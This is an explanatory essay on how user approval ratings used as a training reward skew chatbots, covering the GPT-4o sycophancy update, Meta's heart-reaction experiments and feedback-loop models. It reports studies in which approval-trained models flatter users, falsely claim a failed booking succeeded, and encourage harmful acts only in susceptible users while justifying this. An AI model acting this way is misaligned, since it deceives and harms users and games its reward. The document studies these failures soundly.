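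When the training data included a person's other ratings, their demographic details improved the model's predictions a little, and their ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For people who were not in the training data, demographics barely helped.

Even the small improvement for familiar raters came mostly from recognising individuals. It was largest for people with a unique combination of traits. If a dataset has only one Black man in his sixties with a graduate degree, those details identify him. People who shared their combination with many others saw no consistent improvement. These results favour learning from individuals' own feedback, as personalised models do, over guessing their preferences from a profile.

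Average differences between groups were also small. Occhipinti and colleagues put the ratings from three of the same datasets on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters scored texts 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, the largest difference for any racial or gender group on the three tasks. Women scored texts only 0.003 more offensive than the overall average. But when the researchers told the instruction-trained models to answer as a woman, the models raised their ratings by 0.039. A company that used a prompt like this to replace missing female raters would add a stereotype to its data.

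Who does the rating can still affect the model even when a rater's group poorly predicts their individual choices, because a reward model learns from totals. Suppose 52% of women and 48% of men prefer answer A to answer B. Knowing someone's gender raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly only from 50% to 52%. But with the weak penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), a chatbot that started out giving each answer half the time would give A 69% of the time after training on women's ratings alone and 31% of the time after training on men's alone.

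The effect was smaller in Ali and colleagues' experiment, where the models differed by only 0.035 to 0.049. Those models were trained on little data, so larger training runs might produce larger differences, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Applying the results to a real chatbot

Training on women's ratings alone or men's alone is an extreme comparison, because real feedback contains both. OpenAI estimates that 80% of ChatGPT's first weekly users were men. If toxicity changed in proportion to the mix, a group like that would produce a model only about 0.01 more toxic than an evenly split group would (0.3 × 0.035). OpenAI's own trainers and safety rules would have reduced the effect further. But the effect may not be proportional, since a small change in the mix can change a model's default behavior when raters are almost evenly split on it.

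Gender, politics and ethnicity may also be the wrong traits to examine, because people who rate chatbots may differ from other users mainly in their enthusiasm for AI, their patience or how annoyed they were by an answer. The participants in these experiments had agreed to rate whatever answers they saw, so the results don't show what happens when angry users are more likely than satisfied ones to leave a rating.

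A closer test would use answers that a chatbot's users had already rated. The company could pay a random sample of users who never rate answers to judge the same ones, then train one copy of the model on each set of ratings. The difference between the two copies would show how much the model depends on which users choose to leave ratings.

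## What does a model learn when user approval is the reward?

A model learns to produce whatever people approve of when they choose to react, which is often at emotional moments. Someone may put a heart on a comforting message after a bad day and ignore ten correct answers about a tax form the next morning. Even if a company balanced its raters perfectly by age, gender and country, its model could still learn mostly from reactions to comforting messages.

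### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

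OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates using reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals with different weights. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

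Adding a thumbs signal can lead a model to favor praise over honest criticism even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan (the numbers here are invented). The main signal scores honest criticism 1 point above praise, and the thumbs signal scores praise 2 points above criticism. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, criticism scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the main signal's weight drops to 60%, praise scores 0.2 points higher (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1).

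OpenAI attributes the sycophancy only partly to the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In some cases, memory made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

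OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new version generally did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward.

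Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It also said it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI began to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat faults in personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback, and it planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers might notice problems that don't show up in an A/B test, but they would be another self-selected group.

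### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

OpenAI gave no figures for its thumbs reward, but Meta has published some for a similar one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the hearts that users can add by pressing and holding a message.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. If the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return, since someone who already likes the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

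About 0.1% of messages got a heart, mostly in chats where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often gave hearts as a friendly way to end the conversation. Nie and colleagues saw the same habit with thumbs-ups for Meta's AI characters.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. A message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a correct answer that the user read and closed had the same label as a bad one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it distinguished true answers from false ones poorly, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

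The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the hearts counted. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
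| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The training also changed the tone of all the other messages. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

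The training also taught the chatbot to say goodbye when the conversation didn't call for it, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. In one example, the moderate version answered a greeting with a farewell. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn when the user's message was unclear.

Han and colleagues say in their summary that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but they also report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between the underlying scores are meaningful. Under the usual formula, the 0.25-point gap between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This is a modest loss, but Meta accepted it in exchange for 28 more hearts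 in every 100,000 messages.

Rewarding a different user reaction would have led to a different model. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and what users wrote after them. For each new message, they generated 20 possible answers and picked the one most likely to produce a chosen reaction. When the aim was to get any reply, 24.5% of the answers were controversial and 12.5% unfriendly, compared with 17% and 9% for the original BlenderBot. When the aim was a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial and 6% unfriendly. Both cases used the same chats, so the difference came from the choice of reaction.

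### Higher ratings for riskier chats

Cheerful goodbyes are a fairly harmless side effect, but Sharma and colleagues looked for a more serious one in conversations with Claude. They had a language model label each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, a chat counts as risky for beliefs if Claude confirms a user's theory that their family is spying on them, and as risky for actions if Claude writes a breakup message that the user seems ready to send unchanged.

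Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk to beliefs. Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked at the time of the study, reported severe risks to value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and to actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

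The researchers then examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-ups. The share was higher among conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each topic, so the cause isn't simply that people rate personal chats more generously than coding sessions.

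Timing may explain some of the gap. The share of thumbs-ups rose from about 73% in December 2024 to nearly 84% in October 2025, and risky chats became more common over the same period. Even if users had rated risky and safe chats equally within each month, the risky ones would have averaged better ratings because more of them came from later months. This effect could add at most about four percentage points, since no month was more than four points above the overall figure.

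Users gave much lower ratings when the conversation showed signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, which suggests people's approval can fade once they see the results. But an action was labelled as distorted only if the user expressed regret or something like it, so low ratings for these chats are to be expected. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average.

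Sharma and colleagues interpret the ratings cautiously because each one covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic adds that people who rate chats may differ from other users and probably rate those that went especially well or badly.

The people who rate chats, or the chats they choose to rate, may also have changed. Risky chats became more common among the rated ones, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers can't tell whether the models, the users or rating habits caused the rise. Better models may have left people with fewer ordinary faults to report. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 400 complaints about broken code and 40 risky chats (these numbers are also invented). If the next model halves the coding complaints, the total falls to 800 and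 the same 40 chats make up 5% of the ratings instead of 4%, so the feedback becomes more personal even though nobody's behaviour in personal chats has changed.

The higher thumbs-up rate for risky answers would matter less if later stages of training filtered those answers out. To test whether they do, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit risky answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best. Its picks were risky about as often as answers chosen at random. So this reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for risky answers, but it did little to discourage them either.

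### Models that single out susceptible users

A model trained for user approval can also learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users, before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model played the users and rated the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already had safety training. After each round of training on these ratings, the updated model talked to the simulated users again.

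In one setting, users asked a chatbot to book something, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. When all of these users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

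The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by 1 point and lowers anyone else's by 1 point. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average (0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 1). A chatbot that could recognise the susceptible users and encouraged only them would gain just 0.02 points, but no lower ratings would offset that gain.

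The chatbot recognised these users from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on it. The result also held when the notes contained other clues instead. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did not help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead.

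These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. Their ratings were the only training reward. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would rate this way.

Later work makes that assumption more believable. Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave high ratings to chats that could harm them, and that such chats were more common when the user seemed vulnerable. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts at Meta, also with real users, had milder results, probably because the model was also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, which limited what it could gain from hearts. But they measured averages over many users and broad types of conversation, and an average would hardly move if a model treated one user in fifty badly. None of these studies shows a public chatbot singling out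 susceptible people, but they weren't designed to rule that out.

### Are the raters unusual, or is approval a poor measure?

Two explanations fit most of these results. People who click a heart or a thumb may like flattery more than other users do. Or nearly everyone may like flattery while reading it, in which case approval would mislead a company even if every user rated every answer.

An experiment on flattery supports the second explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered a conflict with another person and got an AI's response to it. Every participant rated the response, so the results did not depend on who chose to rate. Sycophantic responses scored 0.62 points higher for quality on the rating scale and raised people's intention to use the AI again by 0.76 points. They also made people more convinced that they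 were right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the relationship. The gains in quality and in the intention to return were smaller when the AI had a more human-like manner.

Pang and colleagues' results point to the same conclusion, because the same users' reactions produced a friendlier or a more hostile chatbot depending on which reaction was rewarded. In the booking example, the users don't have to be unusual, because anyone would thank a chatbot that reported a successful booking if they couldn't see that the booking had failed.

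There is much less evidence on whether the people who give feedback are unusual. Users gave hearts to 0.1% of messages, few enough that they could have come from a small group of enthusiasts, but Han and colleagues don't report how many people gave them or how those people differed from other users. Hearts cluster around goodbyes, which could reflect a few affectionate users or ordinary users in an affectionate mood.

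To tell the explanations apart, a company could show pairs of answers, one agreeable and one franker, to people who often rate answers and to a random sample of all users, and ask which they prefer. It could ask the people in the random sample again a month later, when they know how the advice turned out. The table gives invented percentages of people who prefer the agreeable answer.

| If the cause is | Frequent raters, at once | Random users, at once | Random users, a month later |
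|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual raters | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| A poor measure | 65% | 65% | 45% |
| Both | 65% | 55% | 45% |

The company would also have to pick the conversations at random, or goodbyes and emotional chats would still be over-represented. It would need a high response rate after a month, because the people who reply might again be those with the strongest feelings.

None of the companies has published such a comparison. There is already fairly good evidence that approval is misleading when a model flatters users about their personal conflicts, and a representative sample of raters would not solve that problem. Unusual raters could make it worse by pushing the model to agree more than the average user wants even while reading the reply.

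### Perhaps people want what they approve of

Calling approval a poor measure assumes that people's real interests differ from what they reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could instead mean people have a robust desire to defer. Anthropic points out that users in the risky conversations actively asked Claude to tell them what to do, judge whether they were wrong, or write a message they could send, and that they usually accepted the answer. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to have one written, just as a patient may be glad to let a doctor decide. The labels record a risk of harm, and most of these users may never be harmed.

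This objection has merit, because the alternative is that someone else decides what is good for the user. Han and colleagues make a similar case for training on user reactions, since paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose values may differ from those of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty for models trained to promote people's wellbeing, which have to weigh what people want in the moment against what they say they want after more time to reflect.

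The objection is strongest for matters of taste. If a user likes exclamation marks and a warm goodbye, no hidden fact would change their mind. But users sometimes approve of an answer because they are mistaken, and then the objection is weak. The user with the failed booking wanted a ticket, and a person who asks whether their family is spying on them presumably wants to know the truth. Asking these users again a month later may not help, because users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving good ratings. A company can find these errors only by checking the answers against something other than the user's opinion.

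Even people who knowingly prefer flattery don't need a flattering default. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said one default could not suit 500 million people and that it would let users choose among several personalities. A user who picks a flattering personality affects only their own chats, while a thumbs-up used in training can change everyone else's answers.

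## Can each model narrow the group that trains the next one?

In theory, each model can narrow the group that trains the next one. A model that suits some users better than others may keep more of them, and the people who stay supply more of the chats and ratings that train its successor. The successor then suits them even better, and more of the others leave. Nobody has shown this loop operating in a public chatbot, and the published figures on who uses ChatGPT mostly suggest that its user base is broadening.

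### How a small gap can grow

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described the loop four years before ChatGPT appeared. Their main example was speech recognition, where people with less common accents get more errors, give up and stop supplying data. In their model, the size of a group in the next round is:

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b

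Here R is the group's average loss, which measures how badly the current model serves it. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers. Each round, the company retrains the model to minimize the average loss across its current users, so larger groups have more influence.

In an invented example, a chatbot starts with 60 users who like detailed answers and 40 who like brief ones. It gives detailed answers, so each round it keeps 90% of the users who like detail but only 70% of those who like brevity. Ten new users join each group every round.

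| Round | Users who like detail | Users who like brevity | Share who like detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 64 | 38 | 63% |
| 5 | 76 | 34 | 69% |
| 10 | 86 | 34 | 72% |
| 20 | 95 | 33 | 74% |
| Eventually | 100 | 33 | 75% |

A group's size stops changing when as many people join as leave, which happens at b / (1 − ν) users. That is 10 / 0.1 = 100 users for detail and 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33 for brevity.

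Newcomers can offset the losses. If 30 people who like brevity join each round instead of 10, both groups settle at 100. But the company's data would still be misleading, because three-quarters of the people who try the chatbot like brevity but only half of its users do.

So far only the audience has changed, while the model has stayed the same. The loop begins when the company retrains the model on chats from the people who remain. With ten newcomers per group, as before, suppose retraining raises the share who stay to 92% among people who like detail and cuts it to 60% among the others. The groups then approach 125 and 25 users respectively, so 83% of the audience likes detail.

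Hashimoto and colleagues also show that the groups don't have to start out unequal. In one of their examples, half the users want the value −1 and half want 1, which could stand for short and long answers. A user's loss is the squared distance between what they want and what they get. The model starts at 0, which serves both groups equally well. Random variation then makes one group slightly larger, and retraining moves the model slightly towards it. For this example, their condition for whether the imbalance grows comes down to:

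r + 2s > 1

Here r is the share of users who stay when the model is at 0, and s is how steeply that share falls as the loss rises. If r is 60% and the share falls by 10 percentage points for each extra unit of loss, r + 2s is 0.8 and the imbalance shrinks by a fifth each round. If the share falls by 30 points instead, the sum is 1.2 and the imbalance grows by a fifth each round. With the retention function that Hashimoto and colleagues chose, the sum is about 1.1, so a split of 51% to 49% keeps widening until the model serves only one group.

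The loop therefore occurs only if users leave readily when the model gets worse for them and the model can't satisfy all the groups at once. If the chatbot could identify which users wanted short answers, it would avoid the conflict, and the imbalance would fade.

It can also take a long time to appear. In a simulation with two equal groups, the model usually took about 300 rounds of retraining to become much less accurate for one of them. Meta's AI characters had gone through 15 versions by spring 2025. Rounds in a simulation aren't equivalent to versions of a chatbot, but a loop this slow would be hard to see this early.

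The researchers tested part of the idea on people. They built text-prediction systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. 1,000 online workers each retyped ten tweets with the help of one system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put the answers into their formula to simulate later rounds. With ordinary training, about 70% of the people retyping the minority group's tweets would have stayed, compared with 85% under a method that focuses on the users with the highest losses. But nobody left or came back during the study, and the workers typed assigned tweets rather than their own words.

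### Do dissatisfied chatbot users leave?

Some models probably do narrow the group that trains the next one, but the measured link between negative feedback and leaving is weak. Han and colleagues found that if the share of thumbs-downs in a user's first-day feedback to Meta AI was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. If half of users would otherwise have stayed, about 48% would stay at those lower odds. As with the hearts, the link doesn't show that bad answers drove people away.

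People also stay with a service for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), which extends this kind of model, gives the example of loan applicants, who may stay because the service approves them. A chatbot's users may likewise stay because it agrees with them.

The people who stay can differ from those who leave in ways that age and gender don't capture. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* followed 7,955 users of WildChat's free chatbots. Those who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions kept using the chatbots longer. Most people settled on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions, but they didn't become more like one another.

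Habits were also stable among the roughly 12,000 Microsoft Copilot users in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. Over six months in 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of all Copilot tasks, but individual users changed much less. Most of the shift came from newcomers with different habits. The most active users had behaved differently from the others since their first conversations. If people rarely change how they use a chatbot, a company's logs change mainly because people join, leave, or chat more or less often.

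Users who stay also tend to contribute more to the chat logs over time. OpenAI reports that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. It doesn't report how many people had left by then, or whether some groups left more often than others.

Some evidence supports the other half of the loop, in which a model trained on one group's chats serves other people worse. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that prompts differ between periods and groups of users, and that an ability to follow instructions learned from one set of real prompts doesn't reliably carry over to another.

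### Why ChatGPT's user base broadened anyway

ChatGPT's early adopters were mostly male, but its user base later broadened by gender, language and region. This is evidence against narrowing on those traits, because users should have stayed much like the early adopters if the loop had dominated.

Growth is a likely reason. Hundreds of millions of people have started using ChatGPT since early 2025, so its user base could lose many dissatisfied people and still become more varied, as in the toy case with 30 newcomers. This effect will weaken as fewer adults are left who haven't tried ChatGPT, because the mix of users will then depend more on who stays.

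The figures also give little information about users' tastes. Suppose half of the men and half of the women who try a chatbot like being flattered, and these people stay twice as long as the rest. Eventually, two-thirds of its users would be people who like flattery, but the split between men and women would not change.

### Do users' ideas become less varied?

A loop could also form without anybody leaving, if people adopt ideas from a model and the next model learns those ideas from them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs.

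In their mathematical model, each user has some private evidence about a question. The chatbot combines everyone's opinions, and users treat its answer as independent evidence. But the answer already includes their own opinion, so they count it twice, and the chatbot then learns from their increased confidence. The group becomes sure of a wrong answer when:

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each user's opinion, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means the opinion counts as much as their own. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Even millions of users don't guarantee the result, because the chatbot probably gives each person's opinion less weight as the group grows.

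Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on a disputed topic, such as whether a falling population would be good for the young. In each round, an "authority" summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have corrected it.

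The evidence from real users comes from a year of WildChat conversations. Software extracted the ideas people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. Diversity is low if two ideas picked at random tend to be close together. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of ideas most connected with morality, politics or religion.

On this measure, diversity turned downwards after each of the three model updates the researchers could test, two to GPT-3.5 and one to GPT-4. Over the whole year, diversity fell in chats with GPT-4 but rose in chats with GPT-3.5. They also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the same people had changed. All six versions of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

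These results are weak evidence that training on users' chats caused the drops. The method tests for a sudden bend on the day of an update and relies on the assumption that everything else changes gradually. WildChat's traffic doesn't fit this well because it includes bursts from automated scripts. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, but scripts with more varied wording could have remained. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest users, so the result may not apply to most people.

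An update can also change what people ask about for simpler reasons. If a new version refuses more political questions, people may stop asking them, even if the version learned nothing from users. WildChat's visitors could also move certain tasks from one model to the other. And a narrower range of topics doesn't mean users agree, since two people can ask about abortion and hold opposite views. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

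### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), there was no transition period, and old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon replied "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users had it back.

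*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

The protest later grew. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. These accounts were fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, though others protested elsewhere.

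The protesters influenced later models as well as access to the old one. OpenAI (2026) wrote in January that it had restored GPT-4o after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", and that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". The changes included a revised personality, more support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. So people who had grown attached to one model helped shape its successors, much as we would expect from the loop. But they did it by complaining in public, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave their chats or ratings extra weight in training.

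In this episode, dissatisfied users gained influence by staying and complaining, a response missing from the retention model, in which they leave and lose their influence. Lai and Wu both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Users who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to post, and those who had already left because they disliked GPT-4o's flattery had even less.

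OpenAI announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The figure was low partly because the August restoration covered only paying users. Fortune (2026) reported that messages about GPT-4o flooded the chat during a live podcast with Altman, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. A company can therefore break the loop by overruling its most attached users.

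### What data would show a loop

A company would need to follow people from the day they join. It could first have them choose between pairs of fixed answers, to record their tastes before its chatbot has had time to change them. It could then randomly assign users to the old or new version and see who stays with each. Random assignment matters because people also leave when their exams end or the price goes up.

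The company would then have to check how much of the next model's training data came from people with each taste, and whether that model moved towards the people who had stayed. A growing majority wouldn't be enough to show a loop, since in the toy case the share of users who liked detail rose to 75% while the model stayed the same. If there is a loop, the gap between how long each group stays should widen from one version to the next. It should widen less if the company trains a copy of the model on the tastes of everyone who joined, including those who left.

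No company appears to have published such data. OpenAI's statistics show how the mix of users has changed, but not who left or what they wanted. The Copilot study followed individuals for up to six months but didn't connect their tastes to the training of later models. Meta has tested successive versions on randomly chosen users, which is the hardest part to arrange. But its published results are averages from seven-day tests, which are too short to show who gives up over several months.

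## Can the skew be corrected, and whom should feedback represent?

Companies can correct some of the skew, but they first have to decide whom the feedback should represent, and more ratings can't settle that choice. In the earlier example, professional writers mostly preferred blunt comments on their drafts, while hobbyists mostly preferred gentle ones. If every user counts equally, the gentle answer should be the default. If people count in proportion to how many requests they send, and professionals send 70% of them, the blunt answer wins 56.5% of comparisons and becomes the default. If the company wants to represent everyone who writes, and only a tenth of them are professionals, the blunt answer wins just 29.5%.

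### Whom should the feedback represent?

Current users are the easiest group to represent, because they read the answers and the company can study them. Han and colleagues' argument for training on user reactions supports this choice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it has revised the public rules for its models partly because of what it learned about users' preferences.

But who uses a chatbot now depends partly on how earlier versions behaved. People who disliked it and left no longer give feedback, so a company that matches its feedback to its current users could strengthen the narrowing loop. An answer can also affect people other than the user, such as an ex-partner who receives a message the chatbot helped write.

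Others want the whole public to have a say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues see a growing consensus that developers should not decide this alone. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which tests ways of gathering public input on AI, considers such input crucial because AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale.

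Still, someone who has never used a chatbot may have no useful opinion on how long an answer about spreadsheets should be. The company also has to decide which public the feedback should represent. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a chatbot matched to US adults could behave quite differently from one matched to adults everywhere.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues say that, ideally, the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect would count. Since a company can't ask everyone, it could pick a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Or people could elect representatives or hand their say to somebody they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues expect such representation to produce a fairer system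 that more people accept. They also expect more accurate feedback on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

It's often hard to tell whom an answer affects, or how much. If a user asks how to object to a neighbour's extension, the neighbour also has a stake, which may be larger or smaller than the user's. Counting everyone equally ignores such differences, as in the Pell Grant example, but weighting people by their stake requires someone to measure it.

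Choosing the right people also doesn't settle how to combine their views, which is the subject of social choice theory. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules pick three different winners from the same perfectly representative votes. The Borda count, which reward models follow under certain conditions, picks C. Tideman's method, which OpenAssistant used to combine its volunteers' rankings, picks B. An instant run-off, which drops the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to the voters' next choices, picks A.

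The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets three reasonable conditions, it lets one person decide everything. The rule must produce a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, rank A above B if everyone does, and compare A with B using only how people rank those two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later research, including proofs that alignment methods can violate conditions a good voting rule should meet.

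For questions with a right answer, a company may prefer people who know the subject. A pharmacist can tell whether an answer gives a safe dose, and most users can't. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who worked on CIP's projects, stress the need to balance public and expert input, according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. But somebody has to choose the experts, and a pharmacist can't know from her training how much risk a patient should accept for less pain.

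Whom feedback should represent probably depends on the question. Expert knowledge should count most when the question is about drug doses, current users' tastes when it is about how long a recipe should be, and the wider public's views when it is about how a chatbot discusses a disputed election. A company that trains on one pool of thumbs-ups for all three is in effect choosing to represent its most active raters on every question.

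### Reweighting the ratings

Once a company has a target, the easiest correction is to count some ratings more than others. Suppose 10,000 professionals and 10,000 hobbyists use the chatbot for comments on drafts. Of these, 800 professionals and 200 hobbyists choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. The blunt answer gets 560 votes from professionals and 50 from hobbyists, or 61% of the total.

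Post-stratification takes the average within each group and weights it by the group's share of the target population:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% = 47.5%

Inverse-probability weighting divides each vote by the voter's chance of voting. Professionals had an 8% chance, so each of their votes counts as 1 / 0.08 = 12.5. Hobbyists had a 2% chance, so each of theirs counts as 50:

(560 × 12.5 + 50 × 50) / 20,000 = 47.5%

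The methods give the same result here because they use the same two groups. Inverse-probability weighting can also use a separate estimate for each person, based for example on how often they chat. Meta's sampling of chats by language and region is similar, but it balances the conversations and not the ratings.

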